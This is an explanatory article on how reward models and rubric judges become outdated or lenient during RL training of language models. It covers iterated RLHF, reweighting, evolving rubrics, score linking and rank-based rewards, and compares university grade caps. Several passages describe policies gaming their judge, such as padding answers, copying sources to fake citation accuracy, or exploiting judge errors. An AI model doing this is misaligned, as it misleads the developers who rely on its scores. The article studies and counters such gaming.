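A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's answers. In the blood-thinner example, half-answers rose from 20% to 70% of the policy's output. A reward model that misjudged half-answers could therefore get most of its first-week comparisons right and still be unreliable on most of the answers it later scores.

More first-week comparisons wouldn't necessarily solve this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the parameters that best match those preferences on the training answers. Even with unlimited data, those usually aren't the parameters that match best on a later policy's answers.

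With rubrics, the problem is saturation. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every answer in a GRPO group gets full credit for it. Such a criterion adds the same amount c to each reward r and to the group's average μ, and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, so it drops out of the relative score:

((r + c) − (μ + c)) / σ = (r − μ) / σ

Criteria that every answer fails also don't help distinguish between answers, but Tian and colleagues keep them in the rubric because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

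Saturation also gives the remaining criteria more influence. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and all four answers in a group meet the first 19. The last criterion is a closing summary, which only two answers have. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, and the relative scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The relative scores would be the same if two answers had met every criterion and two had met none, so training pushes as hard for a closing summary as it would for all 20 criteria together.

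Reward models have no top mark, but their scores can also bunch together. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the answers in a group, especially late in training, when the answers resemble each other. Small random errors in the scores can then decide which answers training favours. The researchers added a term to the reward model's training objective that encourages it to separate the scores. Removing the term lowered an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 34.5% to 32.3%.

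The term is calculated from standardised scores, so stretching all the gaps equally doesn't improve it. It favours score patterns in which one answer stands clear of the rest. That gives the policy a clearer direction, but makes the size of a gap a poorer guide to how much better one answer is than another.

### Collecting new comparisons

The direct remedy for an outdated reward model is to have people compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The experiment tested three decisions that anyone running such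 a loop must make.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference among the small models, but the average and lowest scores worked better with larger ones |
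| Where the policy restarts | The latest policy, a blend of earlier policies, or the original starting model | The original starting model was the most reliable |

After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point got negative reference scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive scores at the same distance, regardless of which comparisons their reward models had used. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and reference scores remained after the fourth.

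Restarting from the original model discards earlier training, but policies that continued from the previous round kept the bad habits they had learned under the old reward model. In the third and fourth rounds, their average reference score never rose above zero, partly because long training had made their answers less varied. Blending did better, though it couldn't fix the worst runs. A company that discovers gaming late may therefore have to return to an earlier version of its policy as well as repair the judge.

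The experiment is small by current standards, and its stand-in rater applied the same criteria throughout. Real raters may apply different criteria by the fourth round, and keeping every comparison would then train the reward model on a mixture of standards. Repeating some first-round pairs in later rounds would reveal such a change. If the criteria have changed, the company should settle on one set before combining the data.

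### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost money and take time. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight is

w = (p_now(A) / p_start(A)) × (p_now(B) / p_start(B))

where p_start and p_now are the probabilities of the answer under the starting policy and the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. If it is half as likely to write A and a fifth as likely to write B, the pair counts one-tenth.

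The method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised forum posts from 62.9% to 73.6% against reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model and averaged over three runs. Retraining twice gave a better result than retraining once.

However, the reweighting may not account for most of the gain. Besides retraining the reward model, the method penalizes the policy for moving away from where it was at the latest retraining, rather than from where it started. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

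The weighting was also very mild. Raw weights can vary so much that a few pairs dominate the training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. With this change, a pair the current policy is a million times less likely to write counts only 1.4% less. The probabilities of whole answers can differ by much larger factors, so the weights still have some effect, but far less than the full correction the theory describes.

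Reweighting can't supply missing information either. If none of the old pairs includes an answer that pads its advice with disclaimers, no set of weights will teach the reward model how people feel about the padding, and the company needs new comparisons.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Huang and colleagues update their reward model at every training step without new human labels. Along with the text, the reward model receives the policy's internal activations, the numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. After each step, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the reward model to score the highest above the lowest. It updates only the reward model's final scoring layer and the part that reads the activations, and freezes the rest, which keeps the computation low.

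Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. In a dialogue test, the length-adjusted win rate of the 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the activations seem to carry useful information.

But the reward model is trained on its own labels. If it overrates padding, it labels the padded answer "preferred", and the update strengthens the mistake. The higher accuracy on held-out comparisons suggests that this did no harm on average, but that test doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy on answers the policy has learned to write to get high scores from it.

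The updated reward model also gave consistently higher scores than the frozen one in ordinary training. Because the reward model and the policy both changed, these higher scores are not evidence of reliable, well-calibrated rewards, though Huang and colleagues take them as such. To find out how much of the rise came from better answers, they would have had to score the same answers with both reward models.

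### Finding new criteria in current answers

The people who write a rubric can't foresee everything a policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer's score doesn't change if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility or the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

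Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such gaps during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the policy's previous version. The language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric before the policy's next update.

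Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. If the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training direction ≤ G × W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria and G measures how strongly the policy's parameters respond to a typical answer. Adding a missing criterion reduces W and therefore the limit. The argument assumes that the new criterion really belongs to the true standard and has the right weight, which the method can't guarantee.

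They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare the tested model's answers with a reference model's. One version of the test adjusts for the advantage longer answers tend to have.

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
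| New criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| New criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing answers produced better criteria than looking at single answers did, perhaps because differences are easier to spot side by side. The policy with the best unadjusted score beat the original model by 25 points, but by only about two points after adjusting for length. New criteria improved on fixed rubrics with or without the adjustment, though much of the unadjusted gain appears to come from longer answers.

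### Which criteria to keep

A method that adds criteria at every step also has to discard some. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model used search results to write criteria for each question, and these were kept throughout. At each training step, the language model added more criteria. Some rewarded useful discoveries in the latest reports, and others penalised bad habits such as copying a source word for word to make citations look accurate. The program dropped any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and of the rest it kept those whose scores varied most.

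Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points, and the gap widened as training continued. The method didn't depend on a much stronger judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this stage of training. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 59.6 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and its smaller version scored responses against them, and 58.3 when the model the policy started from did both.

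Choosing criteria by how much their scores vary is risky. In the rubric dropout experiments, giving high-variance criteria extra weight made late results worse. A criterion can produce very different scores for different answers without measuring anything that matters to a reader.

RARE makes smaller changes, replacing only saturated criteria, up to a limit, and keeping the other criteria and their scores. A language model looks for remaining differences between the answers and writes the new criteria. The judge then scores the same answers on them before the policy's next update. Tian and colleagues tested this on scripts for short videos, training a 4-billion-parameter model four times under each method. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts on twelve fixed measures, and the researchers converted the results to a score out of 100.

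| Rubric for each request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements that describe a desired quality | 73.96 |
| A mixture of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements that describe an observed flaw | 75.80 |

Criteria about flaws may work better because they identify a specific defect and leave the policy free to fix it in any way. For the blood-thinner question, such a criterion might penalise an answer that "lists warning signs without saying which ones need an ambulance". Criteria about flaws also restored differences between scores more often than the other kinds did.

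The scores may be biased because GPT-5.4 both assigned them and wrote the rubric revisions, so the policy may have learned to produce what that model scores highly. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the fixed rubrics, which makes the comparison fairer, and the judgments of people who didn't know where the scripts came from supported the result.

Revising a rubric doesn't always help. When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to the same task, it scored 70.37, lower than the fixed rubrics. They argue that such methods can discard criteria that still provide useful feedback. The adapted method may also have suited scripts less well than the original suited research reports.

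A more direct test of revision used rubrics shared by all requests for a given type of video. The researchers continued training a partly trained policy in two branches, one under the old rubric and one under a revised version. The revised rubric led to higher final scores for all three types of video. Since both branches started from the same policy, better earlier training can't explain the difference. Over full training runs, revising shared rubrics raised scores by 1.08 points, much less than the 3.82 points gained by replacing individual flawed criteria.

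### Training the rubric writer

In the methods above, the language model that writes the criteria doesn't get better at writing them. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to write criteria for judging the reasoning in its solutions. A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model's reward for writing criteria depends on the share that pass both tests.

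Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and four are correct. If three of the correct solutions and one of the incorrect ones meet a criterion, the correlation between meeting it and being correct is 0.5, and the criterion counts. If all eight meet it, it has saturated and no longer counts. If two correct and two incorrect solutions meet it, the correlation is zero, so the criterion separates the solutions but not by correctness.

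On three mathematics contests, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 to 2.7 points higher than one trained only on whether its answers were right. The gains were smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model, and one of its contest scores didn't change. The method requires known right answers to select criteria, so the company in the medicines example couldn't use it directly. The company could use specialists' verdicts instead, but it would need several for each question.

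*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) trains a policy against a rubric writer, without using correct answers. Both start from the same language model. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer writes several rubrics, and a separate judge scores every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts: how widely its rubric spreads the scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely those criteria match a reference rubric, and how much the policy's answers improve under the reference rubric after the policy revises them using the new rubric.

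As the policy improves, the rubric writer has to find harder criteria to distinguish better answers from worse ones. On difficult health questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% when it trained on fixed reference rubrics. The same judge scored answers in training and in the final test, so some of that gain may come from the policy exploiting the judge's errors.

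### The same mark under a new standard

After a revision, better work can receive a lower score. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, the marks for reasoning fell during training while accuracy rose, because the criteria were getting harder to meet. When the researchers removed the reward for writing good criteria, the marks rose but accuracy ended up lower, so choosing between the two runs by their rubric marks would have meant picking the less accurate one.

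Educational testers compare scores from two different tests using a method called linking. They give both tests to the same people, or include some of the same questions in both, and use the results to convert scores from one scale to the other. A company can link a revised rubric to the old one much as it recalibrates a new judge, by marking the same stored answers under both standards. Stored answers don't change between markings, so this is easier than testing people twice, when practice on the first test can improve scores on the second.

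Suppose the company in the medicines example revises its rubric so that a 5 also requires clear advice on when to call an ambulance. It has stored 100 answers from each of three dates, all to the same questions, and the same judge marks each set under both rubrics. The table shows how many get a 5.

| Answers from | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The first week | 20 | 12 |
| The week of the revision | 70 | 35 |
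| One month later | 78 | 50 |

If the company reported marks from whichever rubric it was using at the time, its chart would show 20, 70 and then 50, which looks like a serious decline. But the latest answers are the best under either rubric. The gain since the revision is smaller under the old rubric (eight answers, compared with fifteen under the new one), partly because so many answers already had a 5 under the old rubric that there was less room to improve.

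Sometimes the company needs to convert a number, such as a pass mark. Suppose it also scores answers out of 100, and those from the week of the revision average 80 with a standard deviation of 8 under the old rubric, and 62 with a standard deviation of 12 under the new one. A simple linear link matches the averages and the spreads:

new score = 62 + (12 / 8) × (old score − 80)

The old pass mark of 76 becomes 56. An average of 68 under the new rubric next month would correspond to 84 under the old one, so the apparent fall from 80 to 68 would be a rise of four points on the old scale.

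A link between the two scales is reliable only for answers similar to those used to build it. If the new rubric penalises padding and the policy later stops padding, a formula based on earlier answers will give later ones too high a score on the old scale. The company should therefore keep marking some recent answers under both rubrics. A link also can't recover distinctions that the old scale never made. Forty answers that all scored 100 under the old rubric might score anywhere from 55 to 90 under the new one, and no formula can predict each answer's new score from its old one.

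Testers usually reserve the stricter term "equating" for two versions of a test that measure the same thing. A rubric with new criteria doesn't meet that condition. The converted score estimates what an answer would have scored under the old rubric, but an answer that passes one rubric may still fail the other.

If the judge has to change at the same time as the rubric, the company should mark the stored answers with the old judge and old rubric, then with the old judge and new rubric, and then with the new judge and new rubric. The difference between the first two sets of marks is the effect of the rubric, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the judge.

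When RARE revises a shared rubric, it scores the same outputs before and after, and accepts the revision only if the average reward changes by less than a set amount. This protects training from a sudden jump in rewards. But matching the averages isn't enough, because a revision could replace a criterion about accuracy with one about tone, and the average might hardly change.

### Deliberate revision and drift

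Deliberately raising the standard differs from drift because someone decides to do it, records the reason and date, and links the old marks to the new ones. If the company's raters had instead gradually stopped giving 5s to answers without ambulance advice, top marks could have fallen just as they did after the revision, but nobody would have known to link the old and new marks.

Automatic revision doesn't fit neatly into either category. A training log can record every criterion that OnlineRubrics adds, but with about eight new ones per question at each step, nobody is likely to read them all. This matters less if developers use the evolving rubric only to train the policy and measure progress against a separate, fixed standard. The rubric experiments described here all measured their results against such a standard. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily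 bring higher benchmark scores, which is another reason not to approve a release based on scores from an evolving rubric.

An evolving judge can also drift with the policy, because its criteria come from the policy's own answers. The instructions for OnlineRubrics require every criterion to be based on one of the two answers being compared. If every answer omits advice about a missed dose, no comparison will reveal the omission. Shao and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the rubric writer search results, which may include points missing from all the answers.

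Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics in which the rubric writer never saw the reference rubrics. The writer's reward depended only on the spread of the marks, the variety of its criteria and how much revised answers improved under its own rubric. The table gives the share of available points that the 4-billion-parameter policy earned on two sets of medical questions. The familiar set resembles the training data.

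| Training | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.5% | 56.0% |
| Imitation of a stronger model's answers | 23.8% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| Imitation, then evolving rubrics with the reference | 36.6% | 60.5% |
| Imitation, then evolving rubrics without it | 34.0% | 41.7% |

Without the reference, the policy improved on familiar questions but ended 14 points below the original model on unfamiliar ones. This result shows that the reference helped, but it doesn't establish that the evolving rubrics caused the decline, because the policy trained on fixed rubrics did almost as badly and most of the loss had already happened during imitation.

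The criteria themselves are better evidence of drift. Ding and colleagues also used the writer's rubrics to choose the better of two answers in several subjects. Without the reference, accuracy on safety questions rose from 28.8% for the original model to 53.8%, while accuracy on following instructions fell from 54.0% to 45.2%. With the reference, both improved, to 35.0% and 59.7%. The researchers suggest that, without the reference, the writer drifted towards the safety concerns that are prominent in medical data. They ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. They also warn that an evolving judge could become too narrow or share the policy's biases.

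A company that uses an evolving judge could regularly check it on an anchor set ranked by specialists. If the standard is rising for good reasons, many older answers should get lower marks, but an answer that specialists consider dangerous shouldn't overtake a safe one. Because fixed anchors can't reveal gaming, specialists should also rank some of the policy's newest answers without seeing the current rubric. Where their order differs from the judge's, the company should read the criteria behind the difference before training continues.

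## Using ranks and quotas instead of fixed categories

Linking an old standard to a new one takes work, and the result is only approximate. A company could avoid this by giving up fixed boundaries and awarding a 5 to the best fifth of each week's answers, however good or bad they are. Universities have tried similar limits on students' grades, and AI training already relies on relative scores.

### Harvard's cap on A grades

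In May 2026 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) voted by 458 to 201 to limit A grades from autumn 2027, as Harvard FAS announced. In a course with n undergraduates, the instructor may give at most

0.2 × n + 4

Harvard's plan caps the number of As in a class at 20% of its students plus four, so a class of 100 can have 24 and a class of 10 can have 6. Because Harvard has many small classes, the committee behind the plan expected about 34% of all grades to be As, down from about 60% in 2025. The cap doesn't apply to A-minuses or lower grades, and a course can opt out by grading its students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

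The faculty also voted, 498 to 157, to replace grade averages with average percentile rank when awarding internal honours. A student ranked r from the bottom in a course of n students gets a percentile rank of (r − 1) / (n − 1), and students with the same grade share the average of their ranks. If a course of 100 gives 20 As and 80 A-minuses, the students with an A-minus share rank 40.5, which is about the 40th percentile. If it gives 70 As and 30 A-minuses, an A-minus is only at about the 15th percentile. Raising every grade by one step changes nobody's percentile, unless students who had different grades end up with the same one. Instructors may also submit the raw scores behind the grades to reduce such ties.

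Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) argues that merely recommending a cap on As would put the first instructors to follow it at a disadvantage, because instructors compete for students. The proposal also separates mastery, which every student in a course can achieve, from distinction, which only some can. The A is the only grade meant for distinction, so the cap applies only to As. The proposal argues that if students improved, the boundary for an A should rise and the number of As should stay the same.

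Richard Thomas, a classics professor who opposed the cap, told Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, that it would probably breed "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where students ought to work together. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, agreed that it discourages collaboration in some courses but thought it was still worthwhile. In a student survey, 85% of respondents opposed the cap.

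Another worry is that a student with 97% could get an A-minus because enough classmates did better. Harvard's *Key Points for Deliberation* (2026) replies that instructors should set harder work, so that an A-minus reflects full mastery and an A reflects something more. That would help within a course, but the cap still doesn't account for differences between courses. If 40 students in a class of 100 do extraordinary work, only 24 can get As, and a weaker class of the same size may give just as many.

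### What happened at Princeton and Wellesley

In 2004 Princeton's faculty set an expectation that grades in the A range, from A-minus to A+, would make up less than 35% of course grades in each department. According to Princeton, the share was 47.9% in 2002–03, 46.0% in 2003–04 and 40.9% in the policy's first year. It fell to 39.7% in 2008–09, as the blog post *Grade Deflation at Princeton* recounts, but then rose again without ever meeting the target.

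The faculty dropped the target in October 2014. According to Princeton (2014), a review committee had concluded that people mistook the target for a quota and that it made students feel they were competing for a limited supply of As. The committee found no measurable harm to graduates' chances of jobs or further study. It also noted that grades had started falling a year before the policy began, and credited greater awareness among instructors. A critic of the target went further in CITP's *Princeton likely to rescind grade deflation policy* (2014), arguing that thinking about grades, rather than the 35% figure, had worked. The official numbers only partly support this. The share of As fell by 1.9 points in the year before the policy and by 5.1 points in its first year, so the target probably helped.

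By 2024–25, two-thirds of Princeton's course grades were in the A range. In *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026), Clarence Rowley, who chaired the review, said the committee may have been "overly optimistic" in leaving the matter to departments. Dropping the target can't explain the whole rise, since grades also climbed at Harvard, which had no target. According to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*, some Princeton instructors now use the A+ to mark the top few per cent of a class, although the rules reserve it for work of extraordinary merit. With so many students getting As, these instructors are using the A+ as a rank.

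Better evidence comes from Wellesley College, which from autumn 2004 capped the average grade at a B+ (3.33) in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Only some departments had been grading above that level. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared changes in those departments with changes in the rest.

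| Outcome in the affected departments | Change relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.17 points lower |
| Share of straight As | 14 percentage points lower, from about 29% |
| Enrolment in the courses covered | About 19% lower |
| Students choosing the subject as a major | About 30% lower |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the professor | 5 percentage points lower, from about 61% |

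The policy worked as intended, and instructors didn't give very low grades to make room for more As. But the figures for enrolment and majors probably overstate the loss. A student who moves from an affected department to an unaffected one lowers the affected department's count and raises the other's, so the comparison counts the move twice. The fall in recommendations suggests that instructors have some reason to fear being punished for strict grading.

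Grades fell about twice as much for Black students as for students overall, and the drop for students with low entry test scores was nearly as large. Butcher and colleagues suggest that bunched grades had hidden existing gaps between students, though they acknowledge that pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse. From 2006, average grades in the affected departments rose slightly above the limit. Wellesley replaced the policy with yearly discussions in each department from autumn 2019 (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*).

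Much of the trouble at both places came from people's reactions to the limit. A policy in training doesn't feel stress or pick an easier course, so a company could impose a quota on the policy's answers without these problems. The quota would still lose information, because if exactly 20% of answers get a 5 every week, the share of 5s can't rise, whether from inflation or from real improvement.

### Why uniform leniency cancels in GRPO

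GRPO already grades on a curve, because it subtracts a group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a strict judge scores four answers to one question and a second judge scores each answer 0.6 higher, the normalized rewards are the same for both judges.

| | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
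| Lenient judge | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.087 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The relative scores are the same, so the policy gets the same update. Stretching the scale has no effect either, because doubling every reward doubles both its distance from the average and the standard deviation. Leniency can also vary between questions without changing the update. A judge who is generous only about dosage questions raises all the answers in a dosage group by the same amount, so the extra marks cancel.

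Scoring answers relative to others for the same question doesn't cancel leniency that differs between those answers, such as a judge's preference for long ones. It also doesn't cancel leniency when the judge only passes or fails answers. If a lower pass mark raises the number of passes from one in four to three in four, the relative score of a passing answer drops from +1.73 to +0.58.

The cancellation can also hide real improvement, because the second row of the table could come from an unchanged judge marking much better answers. GRPO then treats a group of poor answers the same as a group of good ones, and reinforces the best answer in each. This is useful for training, since a weak policy has to start from its least bad attempts. But the relative scores in every group average zero throughout training, so a developer who wants to follow progress has to keep the raw rewards.

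Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much better the best answer is. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.12 produce the same relative scores as the strict judge's, although the lead is a tenth as large. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. This variant preserves the size of the lead but still removes the average.

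### Rewards that are themselves ranks

Some developers go further and base the reward on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Suppose a group has four answers, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the other three that it beats. Without ties, the rewards are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. They average 0.5 however good or bad the answers are, so even the raw rewards can't show whether the answers are improving.

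Competition within a group can also do harm, much as Thomas feared for small classes. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to opinion surveys. A reward for this task can favour common answers but penalise an answer for repeating another in its group. With two answers per group, a repeat lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving only the incentive to give common answers.

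As expected, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its error against the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When the researchers instead credited each answer with what it added to the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. For a bonus or penalty based on pairs of answers, GRPO keeps a third of the proper weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. Ordinary rewards, which depend only on the answer being scored, don't have this problem.

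### Comparing two answers

Pairwise comparison cancels leniency for the same reason as GRPO, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that here too the leniency can differ from one question to the next. Comparing answers to the same question therefore can't show that a score of 2 means the same for a question about dosage as for one about side effects.

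The winner of a comparison may also be unfit to use. If one answer recommends twice the safe dose and the other three times, a good judge prefers the first.

Training on pairs may be fairly insensitive to whether the answers are good or poor overall. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained each of two models on 2,000 pairs of good answers and, separately, on 2,000 pairs of poor ones. The resulting win rates differed by at most about 1.3 percentage points, and good pairs gave the higher rate for only one of the models. This is weak evidence, because the two answers in each pair had identical scores, which left little for either model to learn.

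A company can use comparisons to measure progress if it keeps one side fixed. A policy compared with itself wins half the time every week, but its win rate against stored first-week answers might climb from 50% to 80%. Grading both sets of answers more leniently by the same amount would not change the win rate. The company can tell from the win rate that the answers have improved, but not whether they are good enough.

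### Asking a model judge to fill a quota

A company might tell its judge to give the lowest mark to the worst fifth. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tried this by having GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the chief executives of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. The prompt defined a 5 as the best fifth of these executives, a 1 as the worst fifth, and the other marks as the fifths in between. When the model rated each executive in a separate prompt, it gave a 1 to about 0.2% of them, or one person. This rose to 0.8%, or about four people, when it rated five executives at a time.

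A judge that sees one case at a time can't count how many 1s it has given, and has to guess how the case compares with the rest. Nobody has an objective ranking of chief executives to base that guess on. The model did much better in another experiment, where it rated people who had transcribed text from hard-to-read images. It still saw one worker at a time, but the prompt gave that worker's score on one page of the task and the average and spread of all workers' results.

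| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chief executives, one at a time | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| Workers, one at a time, with figures | 22.3% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

The model also came close to the target when it rated job applications in groups of five. But a company shouldn't require one of each mark in every group. A random group of five contains nobody from the bottom fifth of applicants about a third of the time, and its weakest member would then get an undeserved 1.

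In the workers' experiment, human raters also scored workers almost 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when they knew that the score set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's scores hardly changed when its prompt included the same information, which suggests that a model judge given clear evidence is less prone to this kind of leniency.

A program can fill the quota more reliably by collecting ordinary marks, sorting them and taking the lowest fifth. But sorting can't separate answers that the judge marked the same. Only 3.6% of the chief executives got a 1 or a 2, so the program would have to fill the rest of the bottom fifth by randomly picking a third of those who got a 3. To avoid such ties, the program would first need finer scores or direct comparisons, and Harvard wants instructors' raw scores for the same reason.

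### Which decisions need a fixed boundary

Ranks suit decisions about which option is best. A company choosing among 16 drafts, or between two versions of its policy, needs only their order. Most training signals also need only the order, and ranking has an advantage there because it cancels out leniency that a grader applies equally to every output.

Deciding whether answers are good or safe enough requires a fixed boundary. If the company in the medicines example passed the better half of each month's answers, the pass rate would be 50% whether a tenth or nine-tenths of them were dangerous. The same quota would also fail half the answers in a month when all of them were safe.

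A company can keep both by storing every raw mark along with the rank, and by having the judge mark an answer that specialists consider barely acceptable. This borderline answer must address the same question as the new ones. The company leaves it out of the group's average so it doesn't affect training. In the GRPO example, suppose the strict judge gives it 0.2.

| What has happened | Four new answers | Borderline answer | New answers above the boundary |
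|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The judge has become more lenient | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The answers have improved | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 |

GRPO makes the same update in all three cases, but the last column distinguishes leniency from improvement. Gaming would also produce the results in the third row, so specialists still need to check some of the answers that clear the boundary.

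When the company chooses an answer to send to a patient, it should have the judge discard every draft that falls below the safety boundary, then send the highest-ranked draft that remains. If every draft fails, the company should send none and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

Training can follow the same order by giving every unsafe answer a reward of zero. If all four answers in a group are unsafe, the group produces no update, so the policy isn't rewarded for the least dangerous one. But the policy also learns nothing from the questions it handles worst unless the company supplies safe answers to them.

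Harvard's plan also combines the two kinds of standard, with a limit on As and written standards for the grades below. The cap does not hold instructors to those written standards. An instructor who has used up the As may give everyone else an A-minus, and the boundary between an A-minus and a B-plus can keep moving down.
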